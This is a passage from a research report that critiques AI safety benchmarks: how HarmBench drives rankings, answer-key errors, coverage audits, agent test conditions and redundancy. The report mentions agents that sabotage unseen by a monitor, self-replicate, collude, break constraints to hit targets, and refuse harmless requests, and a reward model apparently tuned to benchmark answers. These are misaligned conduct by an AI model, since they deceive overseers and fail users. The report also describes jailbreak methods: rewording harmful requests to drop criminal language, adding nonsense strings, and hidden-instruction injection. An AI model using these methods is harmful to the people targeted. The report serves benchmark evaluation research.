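| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
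| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 are 58 points apart on HarmBench but only 14 points apart on the average.

HarmBench also determines nearly the whole ranking. Each dataset counts for a fifth of the average, but a dataset on which all the models score about the same can't change the order much. HarmBench accounts for about 80% of the gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4, and for all of the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which have the same total score on the other four datasets. Ranking the models by HarmBench alone would only swap Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which are one point apart on it.

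BBQ, the dataset next most likely to affect the ranking independently, may not measure safety at all. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. *BenchMIRT* (2026), an analysis of 100 open-weight models by the AI research institute Ai2, reports that BBQ scores have a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning ability and almost no correlation with safety. One BBQ question concerns a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model can get it wrong by losing track of who did what. A suite of five datasets covering many topics can therefore produce a ranking that depends on HarmBench's 400 prompts.

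### What the remaining spread measures

HarmBench scores would still be a sound basis for ranking models if the benchmark measured a single tendency to decline harmful requests. Stewart and colleagues tested whether it does, using the 398 items on which the 81 models' results varied. These items fall into three types. The 199 standard items are direct requests, such as one for a phishing email. The 99 contextual items are requests to do something harmful with supplied background, such as an existing email. The 100 copyright items are requests for protected text, such as song lyrics.

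The researchers hid a random fifth of the results, fitted several versions of item response theory to the rest, and checked how well each version predicted the hidden results. They scored the predictions by *log-loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a version gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and always guessing 50% gives 0.693.

| Version | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One ability, two-parameter | 0.470 |
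| One ability, all items equally discriminating | 0.330 |
| One ability, with a minimum chance of passing for each item | 0.322 |
| Three abilities, one for each type of item | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, one for each harm category | 0.255 |

The best version with one ability typically gave a probability of about 72% to the actual outcome, and the version with three gave about 77%. The improvement appeared in all five random splits of the data. A version with seven abilities predicted slightly better than the one with three but required estimating many more parameters, so Stewart and colleagues preferred three.

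The 0.470 in the first row is a poor baseline. The two-parameter version can reproduce the equal-discrimination version exactly by giving every item the same value of a, so it should fit the data at least as well. It fitted even the visible results much worse, which suggests a problem with the estimation rather than a property of HarmBench. The comparison with 0.322 avoids that problem. So does comparing versions in which all items discriminate equally, where moving from one ability to three lowers the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263.

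Copyright items differ most from the rest. Models' abilities on standard and contextual items correlated at 0.79, but copyright ability correlated with the other two at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues plausibly suggest that a model can reproduce a song only if it memorised the words in training, even if it doesn't refuse the request. Ai2 found the same split in its separate set of models, where the copyright items were much less related to safety than the other HarmBench items.

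The case for separating standard from contextual items is weaker. Without the copyright items, adding a second ability lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. This comparison also relies on the two-parameter version with one ability, which had performed badly on the full set. Stewart and colleagues say that the result does not establish two distinct traits.

Combining copyright protection and refusal of dangerous requests in one score can hide differences that matter to anyone comparing suppliers. Suppose one model fails 98 copyright items and nothing else, while another passes every copyright item but complies with 98 dangerous requests. Both would score 75% on HarmBench, although most hospitals or banks would strongly prefer the first.

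Combining several abilities in one overall score can also create an apparent difference between companies. Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on overall HarmBench ability, then compared their results on each item. If the items all measured one ability, equally able models should have passed each item about equally often, whoever built them. But 13 items showed a difference too large to attribute to chance. When the researchers matched the models separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability, only one such item remained. A second statistical method gave a similar drop, from 17 items to two.

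Most of the apparent differences between the developers therefore seem to come from combining three abilities into one score. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers estimated the separate abilities from the same items they then tested. If one company's models were better at contextual requests, for example, matching models on contextual ability would hide the difference. When the researchers scored the seven harm categories separately, two cybercrime items still showed a difference between developers.

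The choice of models also limits what the audit can establish. It used the models that HELM happened to test, and many are close relatives that share training data and methods, so the 81 models provide less evidence than 81 independent test-takers would. The audit also has almost five times as many items as models, which makes estimates for single items unstable. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, the 25 HarmBench items that discriminated best in one half kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Adding statistical constraints against extreme values reduced this loss. The finding that one ability is too few to describe these models is fairly secure, because it rests on the whole table of results and agrees with Ai2's finding. The exact number of abilities and the behaviour of any particular item remain uncertain.

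### How wrong answer keys hide saturation

Some of the room above the leading scores may not exist, because wrong answer keys lower the ceiling just as a faulty judge does. Take a test in which the model picks the better of two responses. If a share e of the answer keys is wrong, and a model picks the better response with probability p, its expected score is:

score = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 95% and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. The errors lower both scores and shrink the gap between them from 10 points to 9. If the leading models all score about 95%, the benchmark appears to have five points of room left, although the models could score higher only by matching the wrong answers in the key.

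Land and Bikel looked for such errors in seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. Some are factual multiple-choice tests. In the others, which include safety sections, the model chooses between candidate responses. Stronger models agree with the answer key more often than weaker ones when the item is sound, but tend to agree less often when the key is wrong. Land and Bikel fitted two curves to each item, one in which the strongest models approach full agreement with the key and one in which they approach none, and flagged the item if the second fitted better.

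The method flagged 874 items, including 4% to 7% of the items in each safety section. To check the flags, GPT-5.4 reviewed arguments for and against each answer key. It judged 81% of the flagged items to be either mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% of those that weren't matters of opinion were mislabelled. But GPT-5.4 is a strong model and may favour the same answers as the strong models whose disagreement triggered the flags.

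Some items have no defensible answer key. In nine RM-Bench safety items built around the question "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", both candidate responses wrongly refuse to help, in slightly different words, but the key marks one refusal as better.

The pattern that the method looks for can also appear when a question has no error. On very hard questions, weak models guess at random while strong ones choose the same tempting wrong answer. The method flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a science test that experts wrote and checked. Land and Bikel present their results as a list for people to review, not as corrections.

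Unusually high agreement with wrong answer keys can also suggest that a model was fitted to a benchmark. One high-scoring reward model, a model trained to rate other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the suspect keys on the tests of candidate responses, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to them. Either way, part of its high score came from matching errors in the benchmarks' answer keys.

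Land and Bikel did not study refusal tests, which have no answer key in the usual sense but can have a similar problem if the judge marks responses wrongly. Some of the failures on HarmBench could be such errors, because Stewart and colleagues accepted the two judges' marks without comparing them with the classifier that HarmBench's designers built for the benchmark. If so, HarmBench, the only dataset that still separates the models, leaves less room for improvement than its pass rate of 0.67 suggests.

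## How much of real use safety benchmarks cover

Item response theory can show whether a benchmark's prompts distinguish between models, but not whether those prompts resemble what people do with the models. Researchers study this resemblance with a *coverage audit*, which compares the contents of one or more benchmarks with a list of what should be tested.

To audit coverage, an auditor chooses a set of categories, such as types of hazard, assigns each test item or whole benchmark to the categories it tests, and counts the categories covered or the items in each one. The choices made at each step can change the result, and there is no agreed standard for making them. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), a study of safety tests for tool-using agents, reports that the field has no principled way to evaluate the coverage of different test sets.

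### Why the map and the weighting decide the answer

The same benchmarks can appear to cover either a quarter or four-fifths of attacks on language models. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) collected attacks from 932 papers and sorted them into 507 types, 106 of which they added from their own reasoning about possible threats. They mapped these types onto a grid of 24 cells. The four rows are the attacker's possible aims: to obtain harmful text, take over the model's tools, extract private information or disrupt the service. The six columns are the defences that an attack can get around, such as safety training or a filter on incoming text.

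They then read the documentation of three large benchmarks and marked the cells that each one tests. HarmBench covers four cells, all concerned with harmful text. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test prompt injection (hidden instructions), cover the same two additional cells. Together, the three benchmarks cover 6 of the 24 cells, and adding three more benchmarks covered no new ones.

But those six cells contain most of the known attack types, so counting by type gives a much higher figure. The table shows several ways to count the same results. Iyer and colleagues report the first, second and last, and the others can be calculated from their grid.

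| What is counted | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Cells, without the two that HarmBench tests only partly | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Cells that contain at least one listed attack type | 5 of 19 | 26% |
| Attackers' aims | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Defences | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Attack types | 409 of 507 | 81% |

The 81% figure overstates coverage because it counts every attack type in a cell as covered once a benchmark tests anything there. HarmBench uses only 18 attack methods, but the four cells it tests contain 364 attack types. Iyer and colleagues add that the number of types in a cell reflects how much researchers have studied that cell, which may have little to do with how dangerous its attacks are.

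Counting cells equally has a different problem. Some cells contain attacks that need access to a model's internal workings, which most people attacking a commercial chatbot don't have. A company that runs such a chatbot would want those cells to count for less, while one that publishes its model's weights would want them to count for more.

None of the six benchmarks tests attacks that aim to disrupt a service, however coverage is counted. One published attack of this kind made models generate up to 46 times as much reasoning text, which the operator has to pay for. Testing for such attacks would require recording cost and delay, which the existing benchmarks don't measure.

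The boundaries between cells are also uncertain. When a second AI model reclassified 200 of the attacks, it assigned the same cell 80.5% of the time. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover the use of hidden instructions to extract information, but the grid lists no attack types in that cell, apparently because the researchers filed those attacks under a neighbouring aim.

A benchmark's mix of topics also affects models' scores. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 complied with 44% of the test requests on average, but with only 8% of those about trafficking and 93% of those about surveillance. A designer could make this model look much safer or much more dangerous just by changing the number of prompts on each topic.

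### Which hazards the benchmarks test

The broadest audit of hazards is the review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues. They assigned each benchmark to one of four groups, according to whether people are aware of the risk it tests and how well they understand it:

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Known, with preset triggers | 170 | Fixed prompts that test for bias or for known attacks |
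| Anticipated but poorly understood | 33 | Automated searches for new prompts that draw out harmful responses |
| Documented in other research but neglected in safety testing | 5 | Failures on data unlike the training data |
| Unforeseen | 2 | Simulations in which interacting models develop unexpected group behaviour |

The first group makes up 81% of the total, and Yu and colleagues warn that a model optimised for anticipated risks may remain vulnerable to others. That concern is reasonable, but the percentage reflects how designers work more than how much risk they have covered. A fixed set of items almost has to test known risks, because someone must write a marking rule for each item in advance. Nobody knows how many unforeseen risks exist, so the share covered by two benchmarks can't be calculated. A benchmark can also change groups over time, since a behaviour that surprised researchers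 in one study becomes a known risk in the next.

Designers stated which risks they left out for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%). Designers of the rest could fix this by adding a paragraph to their documentation, without writing new test items.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess risks to society as a whole, and its Code of Practice lists 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies to consider. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared this list with all 194,955 questions in six widely used benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each question with every capability and tendency the question appeared to test. Its labels agreed well with human experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions, with kappa scores of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

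The researchers calculated each category's share of questions in two ways. The first pools all the questions, so the largest benchmarks dominate. The second calculates the category's share within each of the six benchmarks and then averages the results. The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels.

| Category | Questions | Share of pooled questions | Average share per benchmark |
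|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 18.6% | 31.2% |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 | 1.0% | 12.4% |

Prandi and colleagues describe the 61.6% and 31.2% as shares of the questions relevant to regulation, but both figures match the average shares of all questions calculated from their counts. Reliability ranks second in the averages, while bias ranks second in the pooled count because BBQ, which supplies nearly all the bias questions, is so large.

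Several categories that matter greatly to regulators had few or no questions. The labeller found 31 questions on offensive hacking, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 15 on power-seeking, 11 on a model's reasoning about itself and 5 on autonomy. It found none on five others: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict or failed coordination with them.

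The small counts are more credible than the large ones, because the labeller applied labels too readily. It counted 88,648 of MMLU's knowledge questions as tests of hallucination, on the grounds that a wrong answer is a false statement. It also labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. It counted the same number as tests of hallucination, so it may have given most of the benchmark a standard set of labels. The doubtful result for Humanity's Last Exam accounts for nearly all of the 12.4% in the table.

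The choice of benchmarks limits the conclusion further. Most of the six test knowledge or reasoning, and 59% of the questions come from MMLU. Prandi and colleagues chose mainly from the benchmarks that developers report most often, because they wanted to know whether this public evidence could support a claim of legal compliance. It clearly can't on its own. But the final six left out biosecurity tests that were on their initial list, listed as SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic use. We therefore can't conclude from the audit that nobody tests for the missing hazards.

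### The conditions under which agents are tested

Many of the missing tests exist among benchmarks for agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 of these benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026. RepliBench tests self-replication, SHADE-Arena tests sabotage hidden from a monitor, and ColludeBench and Colosseum test collusion. These correspond to three of the five categories for which Prandi and colleagues found no questions. Another benchmark in the review, SafeRAG, includes a denial-of-service attack, the kind of threat missing from the six benchmarks in the attack audit.

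Li and colleagues sorted the 40 benchmarks into ten risk categories. Nine are each the main subject of at least three benchmarks. The exception is robustness, which includes whether an agent still behaves safely when a user rewords a request or when an early mistake carries through a long plan. Seven benchmarks partly cover it, but none was designed mainly to test it.

Coverage looks much narrower when the map describes the conditions of the test:

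- **Tools:** 26 of the 40 benchmarks give the agent only a fixed, limited set of tools. Seven offer broader access, such as a command line, and six let the agent plan over many steps with a lasting memory.
- **Realism:** 34 run in simplified test environments. Only five use containers, which are isolated computing environments with real software, or live websites.
- **Usefulness:** 24 measure safety without checking whether the agent completes legitimate work.

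Nine benchmarks cover groups of interacting agents, more than for any other risk category, but all nine use simplified environments and limited tools. A buyer who wants to connect several agents to a company's real email and payment systems would therefore learn little from that number.

Li and colleagues argue that simple environments make agents look safer than they are. In OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks where a safety problem could arise, even when the user's request was harmless. In ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools, the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. The simpler environment may explain this difference, but the two benchmarks also use different tasks and tested different models. Running the same tasks with the same models in both kinds of environment would show how much realism matters.

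They also checked whether benchmarks agree on which models are safest, by running 12 models on four of them. AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both measure how often hidden instructions succeed. ODCV-Bench measures how often an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target. These are some of the results, where a higher score is always less safe:

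| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Li and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. They obtained 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, meaning that random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. Four random rankings would have an average W of 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed less than expected by chance.

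The W of 0.10 is weaker evidence of disagreement than it appears, because it depends almost entirely on three of the four benchmarks. The fourth, InjecAgent, gave ten of the twelve models a score of zero. The only model with a high score, Llama 4 Maverick, was left out of the calculation because it had no AgentHarm result. Among the remaining 11 models, InjecAgent recorded a single successful attack, against Grok 4.20, so it could hardly rank them.

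The AgentDojo scores are also puzzling. Hidden instructions succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on AgentDojo, but never on InjecAgent, which tests the same hazard. Li and colleagues consider the vulnerability genuine because models ranked similarly across four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces. That consistency makes chance unlikely, but an accidentally reversed scale would produce the same pattern. Correcting a reversal would also change the strongest correlation in the study, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, from −0.53 to +0.53. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but checking a few individual runs would show whether it occurred.

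Even if the benchmarks' results were reliably shown to disagree, the benchmarks could all still be valid. A model can be good at refusing harmful requests and bad at ignoring hidden instructions, in which case a test of one is a poor guide to the other.

### Languages and the origin of prompts

Most earlier safety datasets were only in English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024, most of them intended for evaluation. Of these, 113 (78.5%) were only in English, 16 covered English and at least one other language, and ten were only in Chinese. One dataset covered 106 languages, but its makers had machine-translated the items from English.

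Few of the prompts came from ordinary use. About half of the datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Language models generated 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. Röttger and colleagues doubted that such prompts are as messy as real conversations, and noted that the growing interest in deliberate attacks did little for vulnerable people who use a model without bad intent.

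Developers used only a small part of the available safety datasets. Röttger and colleagues examined 29 leading model releases in July 2024 and found that 16 reported any safety results, using 14 open datasets between them. The most popular were TruthfulQA, in eight releases, and BBQ, in six. None of the nine benchmark suites the researchers examined was truly comprehensive.

Designers have since produced many more multilingual tests. *BabelSafe* (2026) lists several, including PolyGuardPrompts, which has 29,000 samples in 17 languages, and RTP-LX, which covers 28 languages. But *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, still describes existing safety benchmarks as mostly in English and the multilingual ones as mostly translated.

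Translating a benchmark does not necessarily add new hazards. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that translated items inherit the kinds of harm in their English source. A translated fraud prompt may refer to a payment service that nobody in the target country uses, and the benchmark may omit a scam that is common there. *XL-SafetyBench* instead uses 25 harm subcategories for each country, based on that country's institutions, online platforms and laws.

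The number of languages listed for a dataset can also be misleading. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined the Hausa, Swahili and French portions of 20 datasets, checking where the text came from, how people had labelled it and whether others could obtain it. Claims of multilingual coverage often did not hold for individual languages. A model described as tested in 30 languages may therefore have been tested thoroughly in English but with only a few hundred unchecked translations in Hausa.

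These gaps matter because models don't always behave equally safely in every language. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on the same prompts in 12 Indic languages and found that the safety verdicts agreed across languages in only 12.8% of cases. This figure may overstate the inconsistency. If agreement requires the same verdict in all 12 languages, it would be about 13% even with an independent 84% chance of the usual verdict in each language. That would still be a serious inconsistency, and an English-only test could not detect it.

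### Which audits measure use cases

None of the large audits measures use cases directly. Their categories are hazards, attacks, languages or test conditions, and a benchmark could cover every category in every audit without including, for example, a nurse who checks a dose in Hindi over several messages.

| Audit | Hazards | Attacks | Languages | Use cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Four levels of understanding | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
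| Prandi and colleagues | 22 regulatory categories | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Iyer and colleagues | Four attackers' aims | 24 cells | Not counted | Not counted |
| Li and colleagues | Ten categories | Source of pressure on the agent | Not counted | Partly, through tools and realism |
| Röttger and colleagues | Five broad purposes | Partly | Counted | Partly, through the origin of prompts |

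The omission matters because many risky uses involve no harmful request. *HelpBench* (2026) tests the advice that models give to people who need help with privacy, safety or security. A model would fail by refusing to help someone whose account has been hacked, or by giving them bad advice. *DailySafe* (2026) covers everyday tasks in which the user's intentions stay harmless. The danger comes from something that happened earlier in the task, and the model has to detect the danger and still help the user finish.

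A use case also includes how people reach the model. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) notes that most evaluators send prompts through an API, a direct connection for software, and assume the public chatbot behaves the same way. The chatbot may also search the web, cite sources or adapt to a user's account, and an API test may not capture these behaviors.

A map of use cases could start from records of real conversations. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) used WildChat, a collection of 3.2 million conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers removed non-English conversations, those flagged as toxic and very long prompts, which left 1.7 million prompts. They found 14,727 about security and privacy and sorted them into nine topics. A benchmark designer could check which of these topics a benchmark has items for. This map could still miss some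 real uses, because the filters excluded other languages and probably some of the most dangerous requests.

Incident reports are another possible source of test scenarios. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, notes the concern that hazard lists derived from theory or regulation can miss failures that occur in practice. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) uses records of real agent failures to find scenarios that automatically generated test suites omit.

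Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI. The harms occurred most often alongside misuse, poor governance or unsuitable deployment, rather than model defects. In one case, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. A benchmark that scores each response separately could miss the danger in such a conversation, because no single message has to be unacceptable. In another case, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and police handcuffed the student. A better benchmark might have revealed the detector's error rate, but not that the school would call armed police before anyone checked.

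These incidents are a poor guide to how common each harm is, because journalists and courts record only some incidents. The two coders also agreed only moderately on what had gone wrong, and Jiao and colleagues treat those results as provisional. Many of the incidents, like the one with the weapons detector, don't involve a language model at all. Incident reports are more useful for adding cells to a map than for weighting them.

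### Whether a narrow benchmark is a bad one

A benchmark doesn't need to cover everything, and one that tests only for bias in English can be sound if its makers state that limit. Röttger and colleagues declined to rate the quality of the datasets they reviewed because a dataset's usefulness depends on its purpose. Prandi and colleagues criticise narrow testing, but they praise the depth of BBQ and suggest that a set of specialised benchmarks may be more practical than one comprehensive test.

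This defence is convincing for a single benchmark if its makers state its scope and the people who use the score respect that scope. The review of 210 benchmarks suggests that about two-thirds do not state their scope. Even when the scope is documented well, users can overlook it, because a suite such as HELM Safety combines narrow tests into one score labelled simply as safety. A buyer who sees only the average cannot tell that the tests include no long conversations.

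Even a clearly stated scope can be wrong. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five benchmarks by combining their prompts and scoring methods in different ways. The benchmarks measured concrete harms reasonably well, but often failed to measure what they claimed to in categories that depend on values or context. Changing the scoring method also affected the results more than changing the prompts did. Adding prompts for a neglected use case may therefore achieve little if the scoring method cannot detect bad responses to them.

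If narrow benchmarks are acceptable, someone other than their designers has to make sure that together they cover what matters. A hospital, for example, would have to list its own uses, such as dose checks in Hindi, and look for a test of each. A published suite can supply some of those tests, but its designers don't know which uses the hospital plans.

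## How narrow coverage leads to saturation

A benchmark that leaves out most of a hospital's uses may also fail to separate the models that the hospital is choosing between. Suppose that people use a model in ten equally common ways and a benchmark tests only two of them. Two models both pass 99% of the items for those two uses, but behave differently in the other eight:

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
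|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (two use cases) | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| Other eight use cases | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| All ten use cases | 95.8% | 75.8% | 20 points |

The last row weights each use case equally, so Model A's figure is 0.2 × 99 + 0.8 × 95. The benchmark shows no difference between the models, although Model B behaves unsafely nearly six times as often in overall use. Adding more items for the same two use cases would not reveal the gap.

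However, the gap disappears only because the benchmark happens to test the two uses that both models have mastered. Ten use cases make 45 pairs, and only one would hide the gap completely. A benchmark that covered two of the other eight uses would give scores of 95% and 70%, a larger gap than in overall use. Picking two use cases at random would therefore rarely produce a saturated benchmark. Narrow coverage can regularly cause saturation only if models do especially well on the cases that benchmarks cover, or if narrow tests are too imprecise to show real differences. There is some evidence for both conditions, but little of it covers every step from narrow coverage to saturation.

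### Similar items and similar difficulty

Items that make the same kind of request may also be about equally difficult. If so, models start to pass nearly all of them at about the same stage. The following table uses the two-parameter model from item response theory to compare a test whose items all have difficulty 0 with one whose difficulties are spread evenly from −4 to 4. Every item has a discrimination of 1.5.

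| Model's ability | Score if all items are equally difficult | Score if difficulties are spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 82% | 62% |
| 2 | 95% | 75% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 86% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 94% |

The uniform test separates models of middling ability much better, with abilities 0 and 1 scoring 32 points apart, compared with 12 on the other test. But abilities 3 and 4 score less than a point apart on the uniform test, compared with about 8 on the other. A test with uniform items is therefore very informative for a short time, then saturates quickly.

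Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a similar formula to the overall scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. In their formula, a benchmark's scores rise more steeply with ability when its tasks are closer in difficulty. They attribute the rapid saturation of many benchmarks to a limited range of difficulty. This is a reasonable interpretation, but they did not measure the difficulty of individual items.

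*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that items in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, were nearly uniform in difficulty, and that both tests gave little information at any level of ability. Desai and colleagues excluded BoolQ and three other benchmarks from their study of 56 benchmarks as saturated, because the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range. BoolQ's questions come from web searches on many subjects, so it is narrow in form rather than in topic.

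Whether similar items have similar difficulty is less certain. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of items in 25 capability benchmarks. They rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1, then calculated how far the items would have to move on average to be evenly spread. The average was only 0.08 for ZebraLogic, which consists entirely of logic-grid puzzles, compared with 0.178, the highest in the study, for ScienceQA, which covers many school subjects. A designer can make a logic puzzle harder by enlarging the grid, without changing the topic or format. The rescaling limits this comparison, though, because it preserves how evenly the items are spread but not how wide their original range was.

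The hazard category affects how difficult a safety test is. Gemma 3 was far more likely to refuse requests about trafficking than about surveillance, so a benchmark limited to trafficking would leave it little room to improve. The form of a request can matter as much as its topic, since HarmBench's requests became much harder for models to refuse when testers added a nonsense string. A benchmark about a single hazard could contain a wide range of difficulty if its designers varied the form of the requests.

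### Training for a familiar kind of request

Developers can also train their models for the kind of request that benchmarks contain. If most benchmarks use blunt requests in a single message, a company can collect thousands of similar requests, without copying any test items, and train its model to decline them. If every leading company does this, scores will converge near the maximum, even if the models still respond badly to less obvious requests.

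The wording of popular benchmarks makes this plausible. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench rely heavily on openly criminal language, such as requests to do something "without getting caught". Few people with bad intentions would write this way. When Golchin and Wetter removed this language from the requests but kept the harmful aim, the average compliance rate across ten models rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench.

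This is strong evidence that low compliance on these benchmarks depends on how the requests are worded. It is weaker evidence about how the models were trained, because the rewording also changed other features of the requests. The models may also have learned from ordinary safety data to react to alarming words, even if no developer trained them to score well on a benchmark.

Guard models, which screen prompts for a chatbot, show a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested several of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The study suggests that this model may have been overfitted to public benchmarks or trained on their items. But the new prompts hid harmful requests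 in professional-sounding contexts, so they were probably harder for any filter. To separate the effects of familiarity and difficulty, researchers would need new prompts that are no harder than the public ones for models that have seen neither.

### Near-duplicate items

Narrow benchmarks can also contain many versions of the same request. Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were nearly identical to at least one other request in the benchmark. At a looser similarity threshold, about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive. At the same threshold, 16% of its items had a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5% in the matching GSM8K sample.

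A model that passes one version of a request will probably pass the others, so each additional version reveals little. A standard formula estimates how many independent items a repetitive test is worth:

effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of items, m is the number in each group of similar items, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a group. A correlation of 0 means the results are unrelated, and 1 means they are always the same. With 1,000 items in 10 groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the test gives about as much information as 33 independent items.

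*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) corrects for similar attacks with a more general version of this formula, which adds up the similarity of every pair instead of assuming equal groups. It reduces to the same formula when the groups are equal and every item has the same weight.

Adding more items of the same kinds barely changes the result, while increasing the number of kinds changes it a lot:

| Total items | Groups | Items per group | Effective number of items |
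|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

If two models score 95% and 90% on 1,000 independent items, the gap is more than four times its standard error. With only 33 independent items, the gap is smaller than its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. Comparing the two models item by item could recover some precision, but not if they differ mainly in which groups of items they fail.

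Redundancy in real benchmarks can be much milder than in this example. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, contains 200 harmful queries, which its designers count as 162 effectively unique ones. Treating all 200 as independent would make the margin of error about 10% too small. But the designers treated queries as redundant only when their text was similar, and a model may also tend to get the same result on queries that use completely different words.

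Repeating typical items leaves the expected average unchanged, so, as *FUSE* also points out, duplicates don't push scores towards the limit. They make the average less precise, which can leave the leading models indistinguishable even when their scores are well below the limit. Duplicates can also hide saturation, because a tester who treats 1,000 repetitive items as independent will calculate margins of error that are far too small, and may report a random difference between the leading models as real.

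### Redundancy between benchmarks

Similar items can also appear in separate benchmarks. To investigate this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 items in total, to up to 192 chat models ranging from about one billion to one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model answered each item once, and the researchers scored the answers using each benchmark's prescribed method. They then removed items with no valid answers and items that every model passed or every model failed, which left 5,067.

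The researchers fitted the two-parameter model separately to each benchmark, which gave every AI model eight ability estimates. They then used *factor analysis*, a method for finding a small number of underlying traits that could account for the correlations between many measurements. This part of the study used the 134 models with a complete set of marks. A single factor accounted for 47% of the variance in ability, two for 69% and three for 77%. The researchers named the three factors after the benchmarks most closely associated with each:

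| Factor | Benchmark | What it tests | Judge | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 |
| | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 438 |
| | AHB | Refusing harmful requests in unusual styles | Language model | 676 |
| | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | 1,318 |
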